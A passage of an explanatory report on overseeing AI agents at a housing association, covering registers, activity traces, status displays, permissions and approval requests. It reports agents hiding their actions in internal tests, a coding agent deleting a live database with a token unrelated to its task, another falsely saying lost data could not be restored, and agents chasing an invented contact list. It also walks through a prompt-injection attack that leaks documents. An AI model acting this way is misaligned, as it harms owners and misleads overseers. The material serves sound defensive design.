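The owner's name matters more than the job title. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the owner of a decision be a person, not a committee, a function or a title. If the entry named only the head of tenant services, it would still look in order while that post was vacant.

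The version number of the instructions would have helped the owner notice the repairs for the neighbouring estate. A search for agents would have missed that work because the tenant agent was already known. A change from version 22 to version 23 gives the owner a reason to check the instructions, although the number does not show what changed.

The list of tools has a limit too, because it shows what somebody meant to connect, and the agent's effective permissions may go further.

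People forget to update forms, so software should fill in as many fields as possible. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* recommends taking the technical details directly from the platforms the agents run on. A person still has to supply each agent's purpose, because software can record that an agent has sent 300 emails this week but can't determine whether anyone wanted them sent.

A stricter way to keep a register complete is to let only registered agents run. Microsoft did something like this when it replaced the system developers use to register agents. *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned that agents would stop working unless they were registered again by 15 June. This was a technical migration, with governance at most a side benefit, but the association could apply the same principle by giving payment credentials only to agents on its list. A missed form or forgotten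 expiry date can then stop a useful agent in the middle of the holidays, so the owner should get a warning a few weeks before.

### Following one task through the log

The register gives the agent's last activity in half a line, and the activity log holds the rest. Engineers call the records of a single task a trace, and each record within it a span. A span covers one operation, such as a database lookup, and includes its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that started it.

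Suppose the tenant who paid twice for her key attaches a bank statement. The tenant agent starts a sub-agent to read it. All seven spans below carry the same trace identifier, which links them to this one task.

| Start | Span | Parent | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.02.11 | A1 | None | Tenant agent receives the request | Task completed at 10.02.55 |
| 10.02.13 | A2 | A1 | Look up the account | Two charges of €35 |
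| 10.02.19 | A3 | A1 | Start a sub-agent to read the statement | Both payments confirmed |
| 10.02.21 | A4 | A3 | Open the attachment | Error: timeout |
| 10.02.31 | A5 | A3 | Open the attachment again | Two pages of text |
| 10.02.44 | A6 | A1 | Refund €35 | Payment service confirms |
| 10.02.52 | A7 | A1 | Send the reply | Sent |

Anyone who wants to know why A5 was reading a tenant's bank statement can follow the parent identifiers from A5 to A3 to A1, where the tenant's request is recorded. Without those identifiers, A5 would look like a separate agent with no owner and no reason to be running. The identifiers also let an organisation search for sub-agents that are still running after their parent has ended. Reid and colleagues warn that such sub-agents can continue invisibly.

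If the refund had been wrong, the trace would probably show where the error occurred. A misread statement would appear in A3, and a mistake in the association's own accounts would appear in A2. Reid and colleagues also describe failures with no decisive step, in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm. Even with a complete log, an investigator could not trace such a failure to a single culprit.

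The practitioners in the Credo AI interviews value "decision traces" even more. These add the model's reasoning between the steps. The model generates this reasoning as text, and it does not always match the strategy the agent actually follows. Reid and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but still consider the reasoning one of the best available tools for understanding an agent's decisions. In a dispute over a refund, the payment record should settle what happened, and the reasoning may help explain why.

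### A common format that is still changing

If every supplier names these records differently, an organisation with agents from three suppliers needs three ways to read them. OpenTelemetry, an open project that develops common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation, is working on shared names for agent records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations such as `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. In the table above, A1 and A3 would be `invoke_agent` spans and the other five would be `execute_tool` spans.

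Under the April 2026 text, an `invoke_agent` span must include the operation's name, the model provider and, if the operation ended in an error, the type of error. The agent's identifier, name and version belong in the span when available, as does an identifier for the conversation. Token counts, which measure how much text the model processed, are only recommended. Separate fields record the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response, so the association could check automatically whether its supplier had switched versions.

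Software should record the agent's instructions and the messages it receives only if somebody turns that on. This protects the tenants' privacy, but it may surprise an investigator. With the default settings, the log might show that the tenant agent handled a request at 10.02 but not what the tenant wrote. The association should decide before an incident which of these contents it needs, because it cannot recover them afterwards if they were not recorded.

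The conventions are still unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41. One release renamed the field for the model provider, and another added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In June 2026 the project moved all the conventions into their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and that the conventions still had the status "Development".

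Two products can therefore both support OpenTelemetry and still use different field names. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to newer names by default. If a supplier adopts a new name and a dashboard still searches for the old one, the dashboard will find nothing, and a busy agent may appear idle. Some products can translate between the versions. For example, Honeycomb, which displays an agent's spans as a timeline, documents a way to rename fields before the data reaches it.

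TinyFish, a company that publishes on agent software, criticises the conventions for assuming that the reader is a developer. The conventions identify the software that ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it, under what limits, and whether it stayed within them. The association can add its own fields, such as the register entry, the person behind the request and any approval number. The Credo AI practitioners asked for similar information, including the permissions active when the agent made a decision.

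### Who writes the log

A log is useful as evidence only if the agent cannot change it. An agent could do so by accident. The website agent can run commands on a server, and if the log is on the same server, the agent could delete it when told to free up disk space. The agent also changes the website's code, which might include the lines that record its own actions. An agent could also conceal its actions deliberately. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal tests tried to hide some of what they had done.

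The harness can write a record each time it passes a request to a tool, and send that record to storage for which the agent has no credentials. The storage should allow new records to be added but not old ones to be changed. The people who run the agent should also be unable to edit the records without being detected.

The outside systems that the agent uses also keep records, which the association can check against the activity log. Each night, it could compare the refunds in the log with the payment service's list. If the log has eleven refunds and the payment service has twelve, somebody needs to find the one missing from the log. The comparison takes almost no effort, and it works even if the harness has a fault that nobody knows about.

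An agent's own account of its work cannot replace these records. If the tenant agent ends its day by reporting that it has paid eleven refunds, that report is also model output and may be wrong.

### Statuses for people who are not engineers

A board member should not need to know what a span is. The rule that converts events into a status has to use words whose meaning is fixed in advance, and each status needs evidence behind it:

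| Status | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The agent is working on a task | An unfinished task with a step in the past few minutes |
| Idle | The agent is ready but has nothing to do | No open task, and the harness still sends a regular signal |
| Waiting for a person | The agent cannot continue until somebody answers | An open question or approval request |
| Failed | The agent stopped without finishing and will not resume by itself | A task that ended without its result |
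| Paused | Somebody has halted the agent and may restart it | A pause order with a name and a time |
| Retired | The agent has ended for good | No working credentials; the register entry remains |
| Owner departed | Nobody answers for the agent | The owner is missing from the current staff list |

The last status can be true at the same time as any of the others, so the screen should show it next to them. It is also the only one that does not depend on the agent's activity. An agent whose owner left in March may work perfectly in April, and only a check against the staff list will reveal that the owner is gone. Microsoft calls such agents "ownerless" and flags them in its registry. Agent 365 also has a rule that automatically assigns them a new owner, starting with agents from one of Microsoft's own building tools. That clears the warning, but the new owner may know nothing about the agent.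 The association should keep the warning until the new owner has accepted the job.

When no events arrive from an agent, it may have no work, or the connection that delivers its events may have broken. The screen should therefore show "idle" only if the regular signal is still arriving, and "no data" otherwise.

Whether a sub-agent is reported as "failed" should depend on the task as a whole. In the trace above, the first attempt to open the bank statement timed out, but the second succeeded. Honeycomb's documentation tells developers to pass a failed tool call's error up to its parent span, which is useful to an engineer looking for faults. But a status rule that counted every span with an error would report the sub-agent as failed even though the tenant had already received her €35.

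### When "running" means going in circles

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers and email accounts and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, and after that the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real.

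The four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. A status display would have correctly shown four agents running.

Common performance figures might not have revealed the problem either. On the overview page of Agent 365, Microsoft defines runtime as the total length of all sessions over the past 30 days, so a pointless search adds to it just as useful work does. The page also shows an "exception rate", which, despite its name, Microsoft defines as the percentage of sessions that completed without errors, "meaning the agent finished the intended task". But an agent can search an empty folder without any technical errors and still not finish its intended task.

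A better display would show progress as well as activity. It could count how often an agent has made the same tool call and received the same answer, or show how long ago the agent last produced something its owner asked for. If the tenant agent looks up the same account sixty times in ten minutes, the screen could read "running, no progress since 14.10".

Such a rule will sometimes be wrong. The briefing agent may check a planning website every ten minutes because its owner wants to hear about new notices at once. A simple counter might also have missed the agents in the AI Village, because their steps varied. Claude Opus, for example, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Only somebody who knew what the event needed could have seen that the work was useless, which is a good reason to show the purpose from the register next to the status.

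### What products offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates. It covers 45 fields for each agent, including approval requirements, monitoring and safety tests. It uses only information that was public on 31 December 2025, and the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

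Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of their reasoning without detailed tool calls. For many agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers could monitor individual tasks. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user had reached a limit.

These figures are a fair guide to what a buyer can find out before signing a contract, although they are almost a year old and a paying customer may get documents that the public doesn't. The association could ask a supplier for the full trace of one sample task. A supplier that can't produce one for a demonstration is unlikely to produce one when the association needs to investigate a wrong refund.

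Agent 365, one of the broader products on offer, has a registry that lists agents from Microsoft, other companies and the organisation's own staff, with details such as owner, platform, permissions and activity. Administrators can review a new agent before it becomes available across the organisation, and they can export the whole inventory for an audit. A map shows how agents relate to each other. At launch the product cost $15 per user per month on its own. Anyone with a suitable role can view the list of agents without a specific licence. One of these roles is meant for people who monitor or report, so a treasurer could have it without being able to change an agent by accident.

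Pozin and Baroudi explain in a footnote that the details in the registry vary with the platform an agent comes from and how it was built and registered, so some entries have only a few fields. Figures such as sessions and runtime cover only certain types of agent. Microsoft's *Exercise 1*, a training exercise, lists eleven fields on an agent's overview tab, including version, publisher and platform, but not owner, expiry date or last activity. The registry does record owners and activity, but an administrator has to look for them outside that tab.

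Orchestry sells a competing inventory for organisations that use Microsoft 365. In release notes from September, Orchestry (2026) describes a feature that lists the agents from three of Microsoft's building tools, scores each one, and shows who built it and which data it draws on. The company says no single place for this information existed before, but Microsoft had put its own registry on general sale four months earlier. Neither company's description is an independent test. Orchestry's feature lists agents only from Microsoft's tools, so Agent 365 appears to cover more for an organisation with agents elsewhere.

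An association with three agents may need only a spreadsheet and a monthly check for its register. The activity log is harder to keep by hand, so the association will probably depend on what its suppliers provide. Many small organisations also leave their IT to an outside firm. In August, Microsoft (2026) began a preview that lets such firms view and manage several customers' agents from one place. If the association uses such a firm, it would have to make sure that the list of its agents reaches its own managers as well as the firm's technicians.

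### Agents that belong to somebody else

A register works best for agents that the organisation controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment, according to the rules that the agents in an interaction have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent involved. The tenant agent and its sub-agents are an example.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. The association might join a repairs marketplace on which contractors' agents offer appointments.
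- In open environments, no central authority exists. The briefing agent works in one whenever it comes across an unknown agent on a public website.

An agent that a supplier runs on the association's behalf still belongs to the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the supplier and the association as jointly deploying a single agent. It needs a register entry like any other, but its work is harder for the association to see. Staufer and colleagues describe how the builder of an agent platform cannot anticipate every use, while the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The contract should therefore specify the format of the supplier's logs and how soon the association receives them.

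On the repairs marketplace, the association can log everything its own agent sends and receives, but it can't see why a contractor's agent turned down a Tuesday appointment. It can learn more only if the marketplace's rules require more disclosure, for example through identifiers for every agent and a shared log. The association should ask about these rules before joining, while it can still go elsewhere.

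A deployment can also change tier without the association deciding to change it. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers may start to receive messages from the customers' own agents. A tenant could tell a personal agent to get her €35 back, and the tenant agent would then be negotiating with software the association knows nothing about.

An organisation might not be able to tell which agents are running or what they are doing. In the Index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from.

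The association can add a field to its log to identify the other party, with the values "verified agent", "says it is an agent" and "unknown". Most entries will be "unknown", including nearly all those for human tenants. Before paying a refund, the tenant agent's software should check that the charge was made twice and that the money is going to the bank account on file, whether a person or an agent wrote the message.

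## What can each agent reach, and how should its permissions be shown?

The check on the bank account works only if the account number on file is right, and the website agent may be able to change that number, though nobody at the housing association intended it to. The register lists the agent's purpose as fixing faults and updating pages on the public website, and its tools as the website's code and a command line on the server. But that server also holds the password to the association's database, which contains the tenants' bank details.

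The list of tools is accurate but would still mislead the board about what the agent can reach. To find that out, someone has to check which credentials the agent can use and what each one gives access to.

### How an agent gets access

A credential, such as a password or token, is whatever a system accepts as proof that a user or program may access it. A token is a string of characters that a system issues for later use in place of a password.

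With delegated access, the agent uses a person's rights. In Microsoft's example, an application that has permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can read only the files that Tom can already open.

An agent can also have credentials of its own, which Microsoft's *What are agent identities* calls autonomous access. The tenant agent needs them because it answers messages at night, when no clerk is signed in. This access isn't limited by any person's rights, so an administrator has to choose the limits. Microsoft's Entra blocks agents from getting some powerful permissions, such as control over every user account, even if an administrator agrees. Microsoft describes the roles that remain open to agents as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage an organisation's email and shared files.

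Several agents may share the same credentials. In Entra, developers create similar agents from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that the blueprint holds the credentials while each agent holds its own permissions, so a thief who steals the blueprint's credentials may gain the access of every agent made from it. Administrators can also grant a permission to the blueprint, and all its agents then receive it without anyone changing the agents themselves.

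Many agents reach their tools through connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a token carries "scopes", or named permissions such as `files:read`. If an agent with only that scope tries to change a file, the tool's server can refuse and name the missing scope, and the agent's software can then request a new token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises the software to request the old scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose any. As a result, an agent's permissions tend to grow as it works.

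The protocol also makes authorization optional. Connectors that run on the same computer as the agent are supposed to take their credentials from that computer's settings instead. So if a supplier says its agent "uses MCP", the association learns how the agent connects, but not what limits apply.

### Working out effective permissions

With delegated access, an agent's effective permissions are the overlap between what the person may do and what the agent's grant covers. Suppose a housing officer can read and change the records of 300 tenants, and an agent's grant lets it read any tenant's record. When the agent acts for this officer, it can read those 300 records but can't change them.

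Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses the same calculation, but the result is correct only if the system checks both sets. If the agent uses its own broad credential when working for the officer, the database will let it open every record, and only the agent's software or instructions can limit it to the 300.

With several credentials, the agent can do everything that any of them allows. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the permissions that three credentials open, the total is E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ E₃. Two carefully limited credentials don't make up for a third that opens everything, as the website agent's list shows:

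| Credential | How the agent can get it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Code token | The IT technician delegated it | The website's code, to read and change |
| Server login | The technician created it for the agent | Files and commands on the web server |
| Database password | It is in a settings file on that server | Every table in the database, to read, change or delete |

The agent can open the settings file, which contains the database password the website uses to show tenants their rent balance. A contractor set up the database account years ago and gave it full rights because that was quicker. Nobody granted the password to the agent, so a list of grants would omit it, but it belongs in the agent's effective permissions because the agent can read it.

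A better fix than hiding the file from the agent is to give the website a new database account that can only read rent balances, and to let the agent work on a test copy with invented tenants. The agent writes the website's code, which runs with the website's access to the database, so a faulty line could delete a table even if the agent had never seen the password.

The technician has to search every place the agent can read for such credentials, then check in each outside system what each credential gives access to. The technician should also test these findings. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw recommends attempting disallowed actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work. The technician should try any deletion on a test database.

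### A live database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. The hosting company, Railway, responded with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on how the agent gained access.

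The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole Railway account. A single request deleted the live volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

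The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked for an explanation afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Whether or not that was the real cause, the permissions had failed, because an agent told not to delete something can still delete it. IMDA advises deployers to prefer access controls that make a tool unavailable over prompts that tell the agent not to use it.

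The accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane complains that every Railway token had blanket permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the set-up screen didn't make the choice obvious. He describes these tokens as limiting where the holder can act, and mentions no ordinary token that allows only domain changes. Still, a token limited to the test environment should have protected the live database.

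The rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. By 27 April, three days after the deletion, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion. The agent sent its request through the programming interface, which deleted immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. Anyone recording whether an action is reversible should therefore check the interface the agent uses, not the one staff use.

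A similar weakness had appeared in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted data from a customer's live database while working in development. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the customer that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself. An agent's statement about whether something can be undone is poor evidence. After the incident, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

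### What software practitioners want to see

Crane had not known what the token could do, although his company builds software. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners decide what to let agents do. Between June and August they interviewed 18 practitioners, half of them in Sweden, about coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. They put the questions about permissions to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or were unsure whether they had.

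| What respondents wanted | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Lasting information or audit logs | 57.9% |
| Finer controls over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| More transparency about the agent's activity | 47.7% |
| A view of what the agent had accessed | 45.8% |

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. A majority would never let an agent have sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and respondents chose from a prepared list, so the percentages don't describe software practitioners in general. The percentages also reflect what people say they would do, and some who said they would never grant access to sensitive data may have done so without knowing, as PocketOS did with its token.

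The interviews show why practitioners wanted finer controls. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Its permissions allowed this because they were wider than the task. Another wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active and how the agent was using files. Practitioners also considered whether they could reverse an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether an action is reversible.

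The study included no board members or housing managers. But if professional software developers want a clearer view, a list of scopes is unlikely to be enough for an elected board.

### A permission summary for lay readers

A scope such as `files:write` has to become a sentence about files that somebody recognises. The association's summary for two of its agents could look like this:

| Question | Tenant agent | Website agent |
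|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Every tenant's record, rent account and messages | The website's code and everything in the database |
| What can it change? | Nothing in the tenants' records | The website and everything in the database |
| What money can it move? | Refunds of up to €200 each, with no daily limit | None directly, but it can change where refunds go |
| Whom can it contact? | Anyone with an email address | Every visitor to the website |
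| Can somebody undo it? | Refunds: only if the recipient pays the money back. Emails: no | Code: yes. Database: back to last night's backup |
| Who granted the access? | Ilse Brandt, head of tenant services | Code and server: the IT technician. Database: nobody |
| When does it end? | 30 June 2027 | Code and server: 31 December 2026. Database: never |

A board member can read this in two minutes and find several things to ask about, including "nobody", "never" and "no daily limit". Without a daily limit, forty refunds at the maximum would cost €8,000. The technical permissions should be one click away so that the technician can check each sentence against them.

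An agent's changes should be listed as reversible only if somebody has tried the recovery and knows how long it takes. Restoring last night's database from a backup also removes today's correct changes, and it can't recall data that has left the organisation. IMDA notes that a change can be hard to reverse when it creates obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale.

Expiry dates can also mislead. An access token may last only an hour, but the agent's software may hold a refresh token too, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one runs out. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to become more important because agents can keep working long after the user's last involvement. An agent whose token "expires in an hour" might have access for years, so the summary should show the date when renewal stops.

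### Permissions granted and permissions used

People rarely complain that an agent has too much access, so unneeded permissions tend to stay. One way to find them is to compare what an agent may do with what it has done. Suppose the tenant agent's three tools contain eight separate permissions, and the association counts their use over 30 days:

| Permission | Uses in 30 days | Owner's decision |
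|---|---|---|
| Read contact details and messages | 1,312 | Keep |
| Read rent accounts | 866 | Keep |
| Email one tenant | 1,274 | Keep |
| Refund up to €200 | 214 | Keep |
| Read annual rent statements | 0 | Keep for January and February only |
| Email all tenants at once | 0 | Keep for emergencies, with a person's approval |
| Read notes on disability adaptations | 0 | Remove |
| Email addresses that belong to no tenant | 0 | Remove |

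The agent used four of its eight permissions. Software that automatically removed the other four would have removed two that are still needed. One is for the annual statements that tenants request in January, which a count ending in early December would miss. The other is for emergency email, which the association may need only once in three years, such as when a water main bursts at night.

The owner should consider whether the agent needs each unused permission. If nobody can say when the agent would need it, the permission should be removed. If the agent would need it only rarely, the association can grant it when needed, provided somebody will be available to do so. The permission used to delete PocketOS's database would probably have shown zero uses in a comparison of granted and used permissions, because the company had created the token for web domains.

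Frequent use doesn't prove need either. For example, the agent may open a rent account whenever a tenant asks about rubbish collection. If so, the association should stop many of the 866 uses, but the owner will discover this only by checking a sample of tasks.

The figures have to come from several places. The activity log counts tool calls. Entra's sign-in logs can be filtered for agents, but Microsoft says the entries may be spread over four types of log because some agents sign in with a user's permissions and others with their own. A sign-in shows that an agent entered a system but not what it did there. The website agent's use of the database password is even harder to count because the website itself signs in with the same account all day.

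### Combinations that a list hides

The briefing agent reads public web pages. Suppose an employee gives it the board's document folder, so that its briefings reflect the association's plans, and then an email account, so that it can send them out. Each request is reasonable and might go to a different manager. Together they let an outsider steal the documents:

1. Somebody publishes a web page with hidden text that tells AI agents to email the documents they can read to a certain address.
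2. The briefing agent opens the page during its research, and the text enters the model along with everything else on the page.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction and requests the board's documents.
4. The agent emails them to the outsider.

This is a prompt injection. The model may ignore it, but the association can't rely on that, so it is safer to remove one part of the combination. If the email tool can send only to the five board members, the attack has no obvious way to get the documents out by email. The association would also have to restrict which web addresses the agent can open, because an agent can send stolen text to whoever runs a website by putting the text in the address.

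The tenant agent has had the same combination from the start. It reads private records, receives messages from anyone, and sends email. It needs all three to do its job, so the association has to limit each one. Software outside the model can restrict each task to the account of the tenant who wrote, and send replies only to the address on file.

Risk can also come from two agents in combination. The website agent can't pay refunds, and the tenant agent can't change bank details. But if the website agent changes an account number in the database, the tenant agent will send the next refund to that account, and the check against the account on file will pass. Separate permission lists for each agent would not reveal this. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every workflow it can enter. With three agents, the technician can do this on one sheet of paper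 by marking each place where an agent writes data, then drawing an arrow from there to every agent that reads it.

A dashboard can flag the simplest cases automatically. Any agent that can read private data, take in outside content and send something out should carry a warning until its owner records how the association limits this combination of abilities.

### Passing permissions to sub-agents

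When the tenant agent starts a sub-agent to read a bank statement, the sub-agent needs only that file. The easiest way to build this is to give the sub-agent all of the tenant agent's access, including refunds and email. But the bank statement comes from outside and might contain hidden instructions, which the sub-agent could then follow by issuing refunds or sending email.

Permissions should therefore narrow at each step. A sub-agent should have no permission that its parent lacks, and of the parent's permissions only those that its part of the task requires. If it starts a sub-agent of its own, the same rule applies again:

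| Agent | Permissions for this task | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant agent | Read this tenant's account, open her attachment, refund up to €200, reply to her | When the request is closed |
| Sub-agent that checks the statement | Open her attachment | When it returns its answer |
| Its sub-agent that reads page two | Read page two | When it returns the text |

IMDA recommends that an agent's authority be time-limited and non-transferable. A parent agent can still delegate to a sub-agent without handing over its own credential. Its software can request a new token from the system that issues them, with narrower permissions and in the sub-agent's name. The log then shows which agent acted, and the association can cancel the sub-agent's token without stopping the parent.

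Similarly, an MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and must not pass such a token on to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a forwarded token can bypass controls and leave the wrong identity in the logs. The rule doesn't cover some things an agent may give a sub-agent, such as a password in its instructions.

IMDA acknowledges that current systems have difficulty when agents start sub-agents, because most permissions are set in advance and most sign-in systems assume a single user. If a product cannot issue a narrower token for each sub-agent, the summary should list the parent's full permissions for every sub-agent, even one whose task is only to read page two. Alternatively, the association can use ordinary software instead of a sub-agent to extract the statement's text and compare the amounts.

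## When should an agent wait for approval, and what must the approver see?

The tenant agent can't work without its refund tool, so the housing association can't remove every risky permission. It can instead let the agent prepare a refund as an approval request and hold the payment until a clerk agrees.

It is easy to make an agent hold a payment for approval, but much harder to make sure the clerk refuses the one refund in fifty that is wrong.

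### How software holds an action

A refund that needs approval goes through five steps:

1. The model produces a request to refund €180 to a tenant.
2. The harness checks the request against a rule, such as "hold every refund above €50". The rule is ordinary code outside the model, so nothing the model writes can change it.
3. The harness saves the task and shows the request to a clerk.
4. The clerk approves, edits or rejects it.
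5. The harness resumes the saved task. It either pays the refund that the clerk approved or returns the rejection to the model, which can then write to the tenant.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* and LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describe much the same sequence for developers building agents with those companies' software. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an approval covers a single tool call unless the person chooses to approve all later calls to the same tool.

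An approval should also cover only the facts that the clerk saw. If the payment tool takes a tenant number and looks up the bank account itself, the website agent could change the account after the clerk has approved, and the tool call would still look the same. The approved action therefore has to include the account number. Just before paying, the harness should compare the amount, recipient and account with what the clerk approved, and check that nobody has already refunded the charge. If anything has changed, the harness should send the request back to the clerk.

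Mistakes in this software can override a clerk's decision. LangChain warns that a rule that holds only some calls runs again when the task resumes. Suppose the association holds refunds once the day's total has passed €400. The agent prepares a refund at 23.50, and a clerk rejects it at 00.10, after the day's total has reset to zero. The refund no longer meets the condition for being held, so the software ignores the rejection and pays. If a clerk answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the other actions may run but still appear as pending, and answering them again runs them twice.

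Requests can also become outdated while they wait. If a clerk approves a refund request from Friday the following Thursday, the decision rests on Friday's information. The association could let refund requests expire after two working days, so that the agent has to look up the account again. The agent's model, instructions or tools may also change while a task is paused, so OpenAI advises developers to store the agent's version with the task when approval may take a while.

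IMDA recommends denying an action by default if nobody answers the approval request. This delays a tenant's refund by a few days. But when the action is an email warning tenants about a burst water main, not sending it may be the worst outcome. Such warnings need an approver on duty with a phone, and a second person to call if the first doesn't pick up.

### Choosing which actions wait

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own limits. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. If the association had applied this literally, it would have held all 1,488 emails and refunds that the tenant agent sent in the past 30 days. Reviewing about 50 a day at two minutes each would take 100 minutes a day, and many of the emails would be routine ones about rubbish collection.

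A narrower rule can use four properties of an action:

- Reversibility: can somebody put things back as they were, and has anyone tried?
- Size: how much money does it move, or how many people does it reach?
- Sensitivity: does it involve private information, or somebody's home or rights?
- Novelty: has the agent done this before, with this recipient or system?

An action that nobody can undo should wait if it is also large, sensitive or new. An action that somebody can undo should wait only if it could do serious harm before anyone reversed it. The association might apply this as follows:

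| Agent | Acts without approval | Waits for a person | Has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing agent | Reads public pages and saves drafts | Submits a form on a website; sends anything outside the association | Tenants' records |
| Tenant agent | Answers questions; refunds recorded double charges, up to €50 per tenant and €400 a day | Larger refunds; refunds to a bank account that changed in the past 30 days; emails to all tenants | Bank accounts that are not on file |
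| Website agent | Changes the test copy | Publishes to the live website | The live database |

The €35 refund for the key would now go out without a clerk's approval because it is small and routine, even though nobody can force the tenant to return the money. Publishing a web page would still need approval. It is easy to reverse, but a faulty page could show tenants each other's rent accounts for an hour. The €50 limit applies to each tenant's combined refunds because the agent could otherwise pay €180 as four refunds of €45.

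Novelty is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a new action may look harmless. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own coding agents can connect to expected internet addresses but not to blocked ones, and they need approval for unfamiliar ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a more general order of checks: first block whatever matches a prohibition, then allow whatever matches a low-risk rule, and send everything else to a person. An action nobody anticipated then waits by default. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would have waited under this scheme unless somebody had listed form submissions as low-risk.

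Many products instead distinguish between actions that only read information and actions that change something. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes read-only functions as usually safe to approve in advance. Advance approval suits a list of open repairs, but reading a record of a tenant's disability may itself cause harm.

### A poor request and a good one

Suppose the association charged a tenant €180 twice for the same new lock. She also owes €240 in rent, and somebody changed her bank account number two days ago. The poor request reads:

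> tenant-agent-01 requests permission to run `refund(tenant=2071, amount=180.00)`. Allow, always allow or deny?

The good request concerns the same refund:

| Part | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund €180 to tenant 2071, flat 14, at the bank account ending 4417 |
| Reason | The association charged her twice for one new lock, and she asked for the money back on 3 December |
| Evidence | Two charges of €180 on 12 November; one work order (links to all three) |
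| Unusual | Somebody changed her bank account number on 2 December, and there is no request from her on file |
| Who is affected | The tenant, who also owes €240 in rent |
| Can it be undone? | Only if the account holder pays the money back |
| If you refuse | No money moves, and the agent tells her that a person will reply by 9 December |
| Expires | 8 December, 17.00 |

A clerk could easily approve the poor request, because the tenant exists and the amount is below the agent's €200 limit. The good request gives the clerk a reason to phone the tenant before approving it.

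The software should take these facts from the held payment and the association's records, not from the agent's description. IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, and suggests it could include a confidence score. I would leave the score out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Showing "96% confident" above the buttons could have that effect.

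Some experimental evidence suggests that fuller requests help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review simulated agent actions. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
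|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
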